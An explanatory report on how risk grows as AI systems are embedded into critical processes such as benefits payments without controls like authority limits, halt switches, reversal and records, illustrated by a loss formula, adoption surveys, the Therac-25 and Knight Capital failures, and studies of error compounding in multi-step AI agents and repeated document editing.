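# How risk builds up when AI is put into critical processes without controls

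## What does it mean to build AI into a critical process without controls?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in data to produce predictions, recommendations, text or actions, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote. Organisations now use AI in critical processes, meaning work whose failure can harm people's finances, liberty, health or safety, or stop an organisation from functioning. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. At the US Social Security Administration, 17 AI uses, about half of those it reports, support service delivery and benefits processing, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

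The risk of building AI into a critical process without controls can grow even if the AI's accuracy doesn't change. The risk depends heavily on embedding, the steps by which a system goes from giving optional advice to being the normal way of making a decision or taking an action. It also depends on the control architecture, meaning the technical and organisational arrangements that limit, detect, stop, reverse and record what the system does, and establish who is accountable for it.

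### Four stages of embedding

Take an imaginary benefits office that pays income support to 50,000 households. Every month it works out what each household earned and adjusts the payment. It buys an AI system that reads wage data and case notes and estimates the income. (The company that built the system is its developer; the office, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer.)

At first, the system is advisory. A caseworker still does the calculation and sees the system's estimate in a side panel. When the two figures differ, the caseworker rechecks them and catches most wrong estimates.

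After some months, the estimate becomes the default, already filled in on the decision screen, and a caseworker who wants a different figure has to type a reason. The rules still require a person to decide, but the manager has noticed that files close faster and has raised the daily target from 20 to 45. At that pace, hardly anyone can redo the calculation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, also makes caseworkers less likely to question the estimate.

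Next, the office lets the system decide claims that the system rates as straightforward. A caseworker no longer clicks to approve them, and no staff member reads the letter before it goes out. Staff learn about these cases only when somebody complains.

In the last stage, the system becomes an AI agent, which means it carries out a task in several steps by using tools and making changes in other systems. It rewrites the payment record, opens a debt if it estimates that the household was overpaid, sends the tax authority a request to recover the debt from wages, and updates the file at the housing office. A wrong estimate then ends up in the records of three organisations.

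Suppose the system misjudges 1% of households at every stage, which makes 500 wrong estimates a month. The expected loss is the number of errors, times the chance that each takes effect, times the damage it does. This loss rises from stage to stage because people act on a larger share of the errors and each one does more damage, even though the system's accuracy stays the same.

In a real office, it is harder to tell whether AI is advising or deciding, and legal duties can depend on the difference. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI is a principal basis for a decision or action. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, many agencies relied on that phrase to conclude that a use fell outside the rule. Sorelle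 Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis, and much easier to say whether AI is part of the process at all. This problem is greatest at the default stage, where the benefits office could truthfully report that its caseworkers make every decision, even if they changed one estimate in a thousand.

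### The seven parts of a control architecture

A complete control architecture for the benefits office would have these parts:

- Limits on authority. The agent may raise a payment by itself, but it needs a caseworker's approval to cut one by more than 10% or to open a debt.
- Detection. Staff rework a random sample of 50 decisions by hand each week, and an alarm goes off if the number of cuts jumps above its usual range.
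- A way to halt. The duty manager can stop all automated changes at any hour, and the office then pays every household last month's amount.
- A way to reverse. The office keeps the earlier payment records, can restore them in bulk, and can recall a debt notice from the tax authority.
- A record. For each case the office stores the data that went in, the version of the system, the estimate that came out, and what the agent sent to whom.
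- A named owner. One official answers for the system and has the power to change it or switch it off.
- An appeal. A claimant can reach a person who is able to overturn the decision, and the old payment continues in the meantime.

These controls depend on each other. An alarm at two in the morning achieves little if the only person allowed to halt the system starts work at nine, and nobody can reverse a change that left no record. Controls also have to work in time. A halt switch that works too late does not count as control under the definition in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. The paper defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious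 harm.

Records and clear responsibility tend to get lost when one organisation's system hands over to another's. An opinion column in the Observer gives the example of a diagnostic agent, a prescribing agent and a pharmacy agent that together deliver the wrong medicine. Each company may have a log showing that its own system was not at fault, while no log shows what passed between the systems. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks published by leading AI developers and found that these do not always name a person or body to carry out control actions or to hold the authority to pause or restrict a system. They add that the companies may have assigned these roles internally without saying so in public documents.

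An organisation "without controls" therefore usually has some of the seven, with gaps where nobody has looked. FedScoop lists the practices that OMB requires for high-impact AI as testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for adverse effects, staff training, fail-safes, appeals, and a channel for users' feedback. The list covers a good deal, but it has no separate item for reversal or a named owner. Agencies have met these requirements only in part. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in development and an independent review was not yet complete. The State Department's inventory had no information on an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

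### Error, failure, harm, and four kinds of risk

Different controls act on errors, failures and harms, so the three terms have separate meanings here. An error is a wrong output or state, a failure is a service not delivered as required, and a harm is a loss that someone suffers as a result.

Suppose the payroll company that supplies the benefits office starts sending a second, corrected record whenever an employer amends a payslip, which the agreed file format allows. The AI system adds up all the records for the month, as specified, and so counts the wages of 3,000 households twice. The doubled income figure is the error. The failure occurs on the first of the month, when the office pays those households too little or nothing. The harm comes when a family cannot pay the rent. The office could have prevented the failure by catching the error before payday, or prevented most of the harm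 by making emergency payments that same afternoon.

Engineers who study accidents also use the concept of a hazard, which is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not done so yet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept from safety science to AI. In the benefits office, the hazard existed as soon as nobody was comparing each month's totals with the previous month's. It may have lasted for a year before the payroll company changed anything, while every performance report looked fine.

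The consequences fall into four types of risk. Legal risk is exposure to damages, fines, prosecution or uninsured loss. Reputational risk is that customers, partners and the public lose trust in the organisation. Institutional risk is that the organisation loses the ability or authority to do its job, explain its decisions or be believed. Human risk is that the people affected are injured, impoverished, wrongly accused, distressed or killed.

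The doubled wages would lead to all four. Some of the 3,000 households fall behind on rent, and because the agent also opened debts, some receive letters accusing them of hiding earnings. A group of them sues, and the office's insurer cites a clause that excludes automated decisions. Newspapers print the letters, and local employers become reluctant to share wage data. Then a tribunal asks how the office calculated one claimant's figure, and the office cannot answer because it stored only the final number. The tribunal stops trusting the office's calculations, including the thousands that were right, and staff have to prove each one by hand. This institutional loss could last years longer than the press coverage.

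### When every part works and the whole fails

Nothing in the payroll example broke. The payroll company sent a valid file, the AI system followed its specification, and the payment system paid as instructed. Two ideas from the study of industrial accidents explain how harm can still occur.

The first is tight coupling, a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow popularized in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled process, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little room to intervene. When the system only advised, three weeks might pass between an estimate and a payment, with a caseworker in between. Once the agent runs the process, the wage file arrives at one in the morning and the payment instructions reach the bank by four. The old delay existed because people work slowly, and no document listed it as a safeguard. Embedding AI removes such delays one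 after another, usually for the sake of speed, so it tends to tighten the coupling even where no one chose to. Perrow was concerned with systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, so that their parts affect one another in ways the operators do not expect. He argued that an occasional serious accident is a normal product of such a design.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on system safety, argues that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system, including its managers, suppliers, regulators and procedures as well as its machines. Kroll and colleagues draw on her work to argue that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be established by testing the parts separately. One of their examples is a machine-learning model that helped decide which patients in the US should get extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill a person was. Because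 less is spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly worried about bias. A test of how well the model predicted costs would have missed the problem, because it was designed to predict costs.

A second example involves ordinary aircraft software rather than AI. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. In the MAX-8 the subsystem differed in important ways that pilots had not been told about, and fatal accidents followed. The narrow lesson for AI is that a good record in one setting is weak evidence about performance in another. A benefits office that buys a system with an excellent record in a different region is in a similar position.

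Perrow and Kroll's group explain accidents somewhat differently. Perrow argues that serious accidents are hard to foresee because designers would probably have prevented any they could have foreseen. Kroll and colleagues hold that in the best-known disasters people knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. The difference affects which controls an organisation should build. Limits on authority, a way to halt the process and a way to undo its actions are useful against surprises because they work without a correct prediction. A named owner who has to respond to warnings probably does more about hazards that are known but neglected. The payroll case had elements of both, since nobody foresaw the duplicate records, but any accountant could have warned against leaving totals unchecked.

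Carlucci and colleagues concede that systems analysis rests on judgement, and that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly list different hazards. Accuracy also still matters when systems analysis is used. Kroll and colleagues call good component performance necessary, but they object to treating it as sufficient.

### How far embedding has gone

Most official surveys find that about a fifth of businesses use AI. In the United States, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The European Data Portal gives 20.0% for the EU in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Britain's Office for National Statistics reports a higher share, around 35% in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023, but excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

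Some surveys give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census Bureau's 18% with 78% from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The Atlanta survey weights firms by employment, so large companies count for more. That explains only part of the gap, because Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) got 32% when they weighted the Census data by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The ONS adds that surveys asking senior executives whether their firm uses any AI at all produce higher estimates than questions about particular uses.

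What firms let AI do matters more to the stages of embedding than how many firms use it, and most have not gone far in embedding it. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of the American firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks, and that 71% of those that have replaced tasks with it have replaced only a small number. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 21% of the firms that use AI had it built into existing business systems (57% of the large ones), while 5% used tools that make decisions without human involvement.

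This seems to be changing, judging by data from Canada. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 13.7% of firms using AI had AI-based decision-making systems, up from 5.7% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of firms using AI rose from 12.2% to 19.2%. The share of all Canadian firms with such systems therefore rose from roughly 0.7% to 2.6%, which is still small but nearly four times as high.

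There is little official evidence on AI agents, and it is old. *AI Adoption Research*, published by the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and could not pick up tools that staff use without telling their employer. Commercial figures are far higher. The Observer column cites a Gartner forecast that up to 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, against under 5% in 2025. Gartner sells technology research and advice, and its forecast is about software products, so it is weak evidence of how many organisations switch the agents on.

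Governance lags behind use. In the UK Business Data Survey, only 17% of firms that use AI have any policy on it, and 5% have a written one. (The survey's executive summary gives 17% as the share without a policy, which contradicts the detailed results.) Among large firms, 56% have a written policy. Having a policy requires much less than having the seven parts above. The column also cites a Deloitte survey of 3,200 leaders in which 21% reported mature governance, but Deloitte sells advice on governance and the leaders were rating their own.

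None of these business surveys records whether the work is critical, and American firms most often use AI in sales and marketing. The US government's inventory of its own AI comes closer because it marks high-impact uses. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before, though part of the rise reflects fuller reporting. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have safeguards they did not report, and the share with missing information has probably fallen since. Around the deadline of April 3, 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The Department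 of Energy relabelled two general-purpose Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which use AI in law enforcement, had published no update when FedScoop checked.

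## How does the cost of one error grow as a system becomes embedded?

The benefits office lost more at each stage of embedding, although its AI system misjudged the same 1% of households throughout. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give a formula that separates the part of a loss that depends on accuracy from the parts that depend on how an organisation uses the system. The expected loss on each decision is:

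E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P means probability, E means the average over many decisions, and the vertical bar means "given". F is an error (the paper calls it a failure), H is harm, S is the size of the loss, and A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. P(F) is the chance of an error, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. P(H | F, A), the propagation probability, is the chance that an error causes harm at automation level A.

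### Deriving the formula

A decision either causes harm or doesn't, so the average loss has two parts:

E[Loss] = E[Loss | H] × P(H) + E[Loss | no H] × P(no H)

If harmless decisions cost nothing, the second part is zero. What remains is the chance of harm times the average loss when it occurs. The chance of harm splits in the same way, between decisions that contain an error and decisions that don't:

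P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F | A)

If correct decisions never cause harm, the second part is again zero. Finally, Srivastava and Sah assume that automation doesn't change how often the system errs, so P(F | A) equals P(F). Substituting the second equation into the first gives the formula.

The formula is only as good as its three assumptions. The assumption about correct decisions depends on what counts as an error. When the payroll company's duplicate records cut off 3,000 households, every component followed its specification. F therefore has to mean a wrong result for the household, not a broken component. Otherwise, the formula would put that loss at zero.

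Nobody can observe the propagation probability directly. Srivastava and Sah show that if acting on an error always does harm, the probability equals the share of errors that the organisation acts on, which an office can count. That assumption is too strong for a benefits office, where an estimate that is 50p out may hurt nobody, so this share is better treated as an upper limit on the probability.

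### The same accuracy, with and without checks

Take a larger benefits office, which makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. That is 10,000 errors.

Suppose first that caseworkers check the decisions before they take effect and miss 10% of the errors. Each of those 1,000 missed errors costs £200 to repair, which covers a phone call, a corrected letter and a back payment. The office loses £200,000 a year, or 20p per decision.

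Now suppose the office drops the checks and 95% of the errors get through. Each of these 9,500 errors costs £2,000 to repair, because other decisions have already been based on it when someone finds it. For example, the agent has opened a debt, the tax authority has taken money from wages, and the housing office has recalculated the rent support. The office loses £19 million a year, or £19 per decision.

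The loss is 95 times larger with the same AI system. The rise in the propagation probability multiplies it by 9.5, and the rise in repair cost multiplies it by 10. To get back to £200,000 through accuracy alone, the office would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 0.01%, or one wrong decision in 9,500. (The comparison ignores what the checks themselves cost.)

### How detection time changes the loss

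The office makes about 27 wrong decisions a day. If a manager discovers the problem after a month, the office has about 820 wrong cases to deal with. After three years, it has about 30,000.

The cost can grow faster than the number of cases, because the oldest errors have had the most time to spread into other records. Suppose that an error costs £200 to repair on the day it occurs, and that the cost rises by £50 a month until it reaches £2,000 after three years. If errors arrive steadily and the office finds them all at once after T months, their average age is T/2 months, so the average repair costs £200 + £25 × T. With 95% of the errors taking effect, the bill looks like this:

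| Time until detection | Errors that took effect | Average repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 780 | £225 | £180,000 |
| 1 year | 9,500 | £500 | £4.8 million |
| 3 years | 28,500 | £1,100 | £31 million |

Waiting 36 times as long costs more than 170 times as much. The £50 figure is invented, and in a real office costs might jump at particular moments, such as when a debt goes to court. But if repair costs rise at all with age, the total grows faster than the delay.

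### What the formula omits

An average does not show how an organisation's errors cluster. If the office's errors are independent, it will make between about 9,700 and 10,300 of them in almost every year, and it can budget for that. A different system might always be right, except for a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that makes all million decisions wrong. The expected number of errors is still 10,000 a year, so the formula gives the same expected loss. In practice, the office would probably see decades of perfect test results and then a year that it might not survive. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and software tends to push them towards the second because every case runs through the same code or model.

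The formula also leaves out repair costs that rise with dependence on the system. Srivastava and Sah illustrate it with an invented lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, 3% of them with an error. Full automation lets 85% of the errors through and human review lets 15% through, so review cuts the monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000. Both figures assume a loss of $50,000 per harmful error. If automation also makes each error harder to undo, as in the benefits office, the comparison understates the difference. Srivastava and Sah do note that an AI agent's errors may compound over several actions before anyone notices, and they list the link between automation and severity as an open question.

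Automation may also change the error rate. It could lower the rate if an organisation tests a system more thoroughly before letting it act by itself, or raise it because a system that handles every case meets more unusual cases. Confidence in automation could also discourage testing, and Srivastava and Sah concede that this may have happened in their main example, the 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital. If it did, a single decision about automation would have increased both the number of errors and the share that do harm, and nobody could cleanly attribute the loss to either.

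### The Therac-25 and the machine before it

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that ran ordinary software, not AI. It allows an unusually direct comparison because the same programming fault in an older model injured nobody. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

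The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the equipment that turned the beam into an even field of X-rays absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was set for electrons while the beam was at X-ray strength, the patient would get a huge dose. On the earlier Therac-20, protective circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this independently of the computer. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all of these hardware protections.

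In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, and the program failed to register the change. The turntable moved to the electron position, but other settings stayed as they were for X-rays, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

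The machine stopped almost immediately and displayed the message "Malfunction 54", which no manual at the centre explained. It also showed a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made and corrected the same mistake with another patient, who died on May 1.

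Meanwhile, Leveson and Turner report, a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then ran without trouble for months. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students were editing the settings in unusual ways and triggering the same software fault. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses.

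P(F) in the formula may well have been higher in Chicago than in Tyler, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. But the propagation probability was close to zero in Chicago because independent circuits, which the machine in Tyler lacked, stood between the error and the patient.

AECL's risk analysis shows how a formula of this kind can mislead. In 1983 the company estimated the chance of various dangerous events but left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and gave no justification. If P(F) is that small, the formula gives a negligible expected loss however many interlocks are missing. According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations commonly multiply together low failure probabilities that someone has merely asserted, and then ignore the risk.

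The error took ten months to detect. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It installed a redesigned switch arrangement and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and the Canadian radiation authority asked for an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time. In April 1986, after five patients had been overdosed, the Tyler physicist Fritz Hager and the operator finally reproduced Malfunction 54 by practising the edit until they could do it fast enough.

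Fixing that fault was not enough, because a different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The patient died in April from complications. According to an AECL quality manager, the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them.

The comparison with the Therac-20 holds only for the two deaths in Tyler, because nobody can establish which software errors caused the first three accidents. The practical lesson is still fairly clear. Leveson and Turner state as a rule that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. The same lesson applies to AI agents. If a benefits agent may not cut a payment by more than 10% without approval, the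 payment system should enforce that limit, because a limit set only in the agent's instructions would rely on the agent to check itself, as the Therac-25 relied on its own software.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The software at fault was again ordinary code rather than AI. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the conditions for the failure had existed for years.

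Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The firm stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted the shares already traded. Power Peg relied on that count to stop, but nobody retested Power Peg after the move.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work.

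At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails that referred to the router and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept trading on customers' orders after they had been filled. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

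Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started up there too. Knight ended the episode with unwanted net holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute while the fault ran.

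The cost of an error depends on how long it takes to halt the system as well as how long it takes to notice the problem. The firm had nearly an hour and a half to act on the e-mails and prevent the loss, and once the market opened, senior staff could see almost immediately that something was wrong. But they did not know where the positions came from, and the firm had prepared no way to halt the system before investigating.

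Basic controls could have prevented the loss. The SEC found that simply double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server, and it faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

The SEC's market-access rule already required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset limits. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011. Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied, but their review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could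 also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

An AI agent that can open debts or change payments overnight can also repeat one mistake at machine speed. The main difference is that a wrong share trade shows up in the accounts within seconds, while a wrong benefit decision may go unnoticed until a household complains. The Knight case is therefore a better guide to the damage from fast errors than from errors that build up slowly.

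### Why the paper's Knight savings are not estimates

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight and conclude that better oversight would have reduced the loss by 83%, and better testing by 90%, but these numbers should not be used as evidence of what controls are worth.

They begin with a loss of $440 million, assume that Knight could have lost at most $500 million, and set the propagation probability at 0.9. Solving $440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million gives a P(F) of about 0.98, which they describe as near-certain failure for each deployment of new software. A broker whose deployments failed 98% of the time could hardly have stayed in business until 2012. The estimate is so high because the left side should be the average loss over many deployments, but they used the loss from the single worst one.

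The result also depends heavily on guesses. If the maximum exposure was $1 billion instead of $500 million, P(F) falls to 0.49. With the SEC's loss figure of $460 million, P(F) is 1.02, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The two savings depend on further assumptions. Srivastava and Sah assume that better oversight lowers the propagation probability to 0.15, which gives a loss of about $74 million, and that better testing lowers P(F) to 0.1, which gives $45 million. Neither value comes from data. The automation levels also seem inconsistent with the paper's own scale, which takes the highest of three scores for decision authority, difficulty of override and slowness of detection. A system that decides by itself scores 1 for decision authority, so Knight's router should have an A of 1, not 0.9. The improved version, with human approval for unusual orders, gets 0.3,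 but on that scale anything below 0.5 requires people to make the decisions themselves.

Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to future work. They estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and a count of the deployments those incidents came from. Until someone collects this data, the formula is useful for organising the question and for showing that an organisation can reduce its losses without improving accuracy, but the size of that reduction is unknown.

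### Do mistakes cost 100 times more to fix late?

In the benefits-office calculation, repair was assumed to become ten times more expensive once other decisions depend on an error. Software engineers have long quoted the rule that a defect costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than early. The reasoning is similar, since one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

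*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that the evidence behind the rule was thin and old. Nearly every citation led back to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm or to related work. Boehm's curve drew on large projects from the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, and the original data points were never published. One later report cited nine sources as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data. Several of the others gave made-up examples.

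Menzies and colleagues then looked at whether defects took more effort to fix in later phases of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it removed. Fixing defects in later phases did not take consistently or substantially more effort. They suggest that modern tools have made existing code much easier to change than it was in the era of punch cards.

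These results may not apply to all projects. Most of the projects studied were short, with a median team of seven people, and Boehm's own data showed costs rising less steeply in small projects than in large ones. All 171 used the same development method, which includes regular reviews and inspections, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. They disclose this and argue that the method mainly improves record-keeping. The researchers also defined the effect strictly, as a late cost greater than the costs of all earlier phases combined. By contrast, workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times more to fix after delivery than early on, but they did not supply the underlying data.

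The study's most important limit for embedded AI is that it covers the 171 projects only before delivery, when nobody was yet relying on the software. It therefore measured the cost of correcting code but not the cost of correcting the consequences, which can be much higher. At Knight, the missing repair was to copy a file to one more server. Part of the fix for the Tyler fault was to clear a single variable later in the program. In both cases, almost all of the cost came from what the systems had done before anyone made the change.

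The study therefore undermines the hundredfold rule as a general law, but it doesn't show that late correction is cheap in a live benefits system. The tenfold rise in the office example remains an assumption. If every correction cost £200 no matter how late it came, the office without checks would lose £1.9 million a year instead of £19 million. That is still 9.5 times as much as the office with checks would lose. A real office could measure how its own costs rise by recording how old each error was and how many hours it took to correct, including hours spent at the tax authority and the housing office.

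## How do errors travel through a chain of AI steps?

The loss formula uses one chance of error for each decision, but an AI agent takes many steps to reach a decision. In the benefits office, it might open the wage file, match the records to a household, convert weekly pay to monthly pay, work out the new payment, update the record and write to the tax authority. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can affect everything that follows.

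### Multiplying the odds

If a task has n steps that must all work, and each works with probability r, the task succeeds with probability rⁿ. A 20-step task therefore succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 36% of the time if each is 95% reliable. For the office's agent to get 99% of households right over 20 steps, each step would have to be 99.95% reliable, or make at most one mistake in 2,000.

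This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that nothing corrects them, and that every step is essential. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly.

Errors in different steps often share a cause. If one misread instruction spoils all 20 steps in 5% of runs, and nothing else goes wrong, each step is still 95% reliable, but 95% of runs succeed, compared with 36% if the steps failed independently. An early error can also make later errors more likely. This doesn't change the share of flawless runs, because the affected runs had already failed, but it can make the failed runs much worse.

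Correcting errors after each step makes a chain much more reliable. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each 95% reliable, and a check after each step repairs four out of five errors and never spoils correct work. Each step becomes 99% reliable, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises from 36% to 82%. Some errors are also harmless. If only 10 of the 20 steps affect the result, the chance of success is 60% even without checks.

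The model also assumes that r stays the same however long the task runs, which is probably too optimistic for AI agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of agents built on large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. It cites research in which web-browsing agents completed 40–50% of tasks in short sessions but under 10% of the same tasks after a long history of earlier interactions. The agents still had access to the information they needed, but they lost track of the goal or repeated themselves. Multiplication alone can't explain that drop, because the tasks had not changed.

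### What 20 edits do to a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors build up when a person repeatedly hands a document to an AI model for editing. It tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

Such a test would normally require somebody to write out the correct result of every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that can be reversed. In one accounting task, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is an error the model introduced. The output of one round trip becomes the input of the next, and ten round trips make 20 interactions.

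A separate program for each field scores the damage by comparing the contents of the two documents. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. General-purpose measures of similarity, including asking another AI model to judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in these scores. An office that asks a second model whether two versions of a file match may therefore learn fairly little about the damage.

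After 20 interactions, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. The table compares some of the scores with the simple model's predictions, which assume that every round trip does as much proportional damage as the first. A score of 100 means the document is undamaged.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 20 |
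|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

All five did better than constant compounding predicts. One likely reason is that the damage was uneven. If each of 100 documents loses 3.2% of its content on every round trip, the average score is 96.8 after the first and 72 after the tenth. If instead ten of the documents lose 32% every time and the other 90 lose nothing, the average is also 96.8 after the first round trip, but 90 after the tenth. By then the ten damaged documents have little content left to lose.

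Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures caused about 80% of all the damage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had at least one by the end. A user who tried the model on a few documents could easily see only good results.

A short trial is a poor guide to how a model will perform on a long job. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were about 16 points apart after 20. Damage also becomes harder to spot as models improve, because weaker models mostly delete content, whereas the best ones mostly keep it but introduce errors. Checking a ledger's row count, for example, might catch a missing row but would not catch a changed amount.

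Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of it intact, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. An organisation whose programmers are happy with an AI agent therefore has little reason to assume that its accounts department will be happy with it too.

The set-up differs from office work in some ways that lower the scores and others that raise them. Nobody checked the document between edits, and no session could consult the original, which a sensible office would keep. But the documents were short and the instructions were complete. GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91 to 60 when the documents were about ten times as long as the shortest ones. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered its score slightly, from 71.5 to 68.3, although the tools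 were basic and, according to the researchers, a better set might help.

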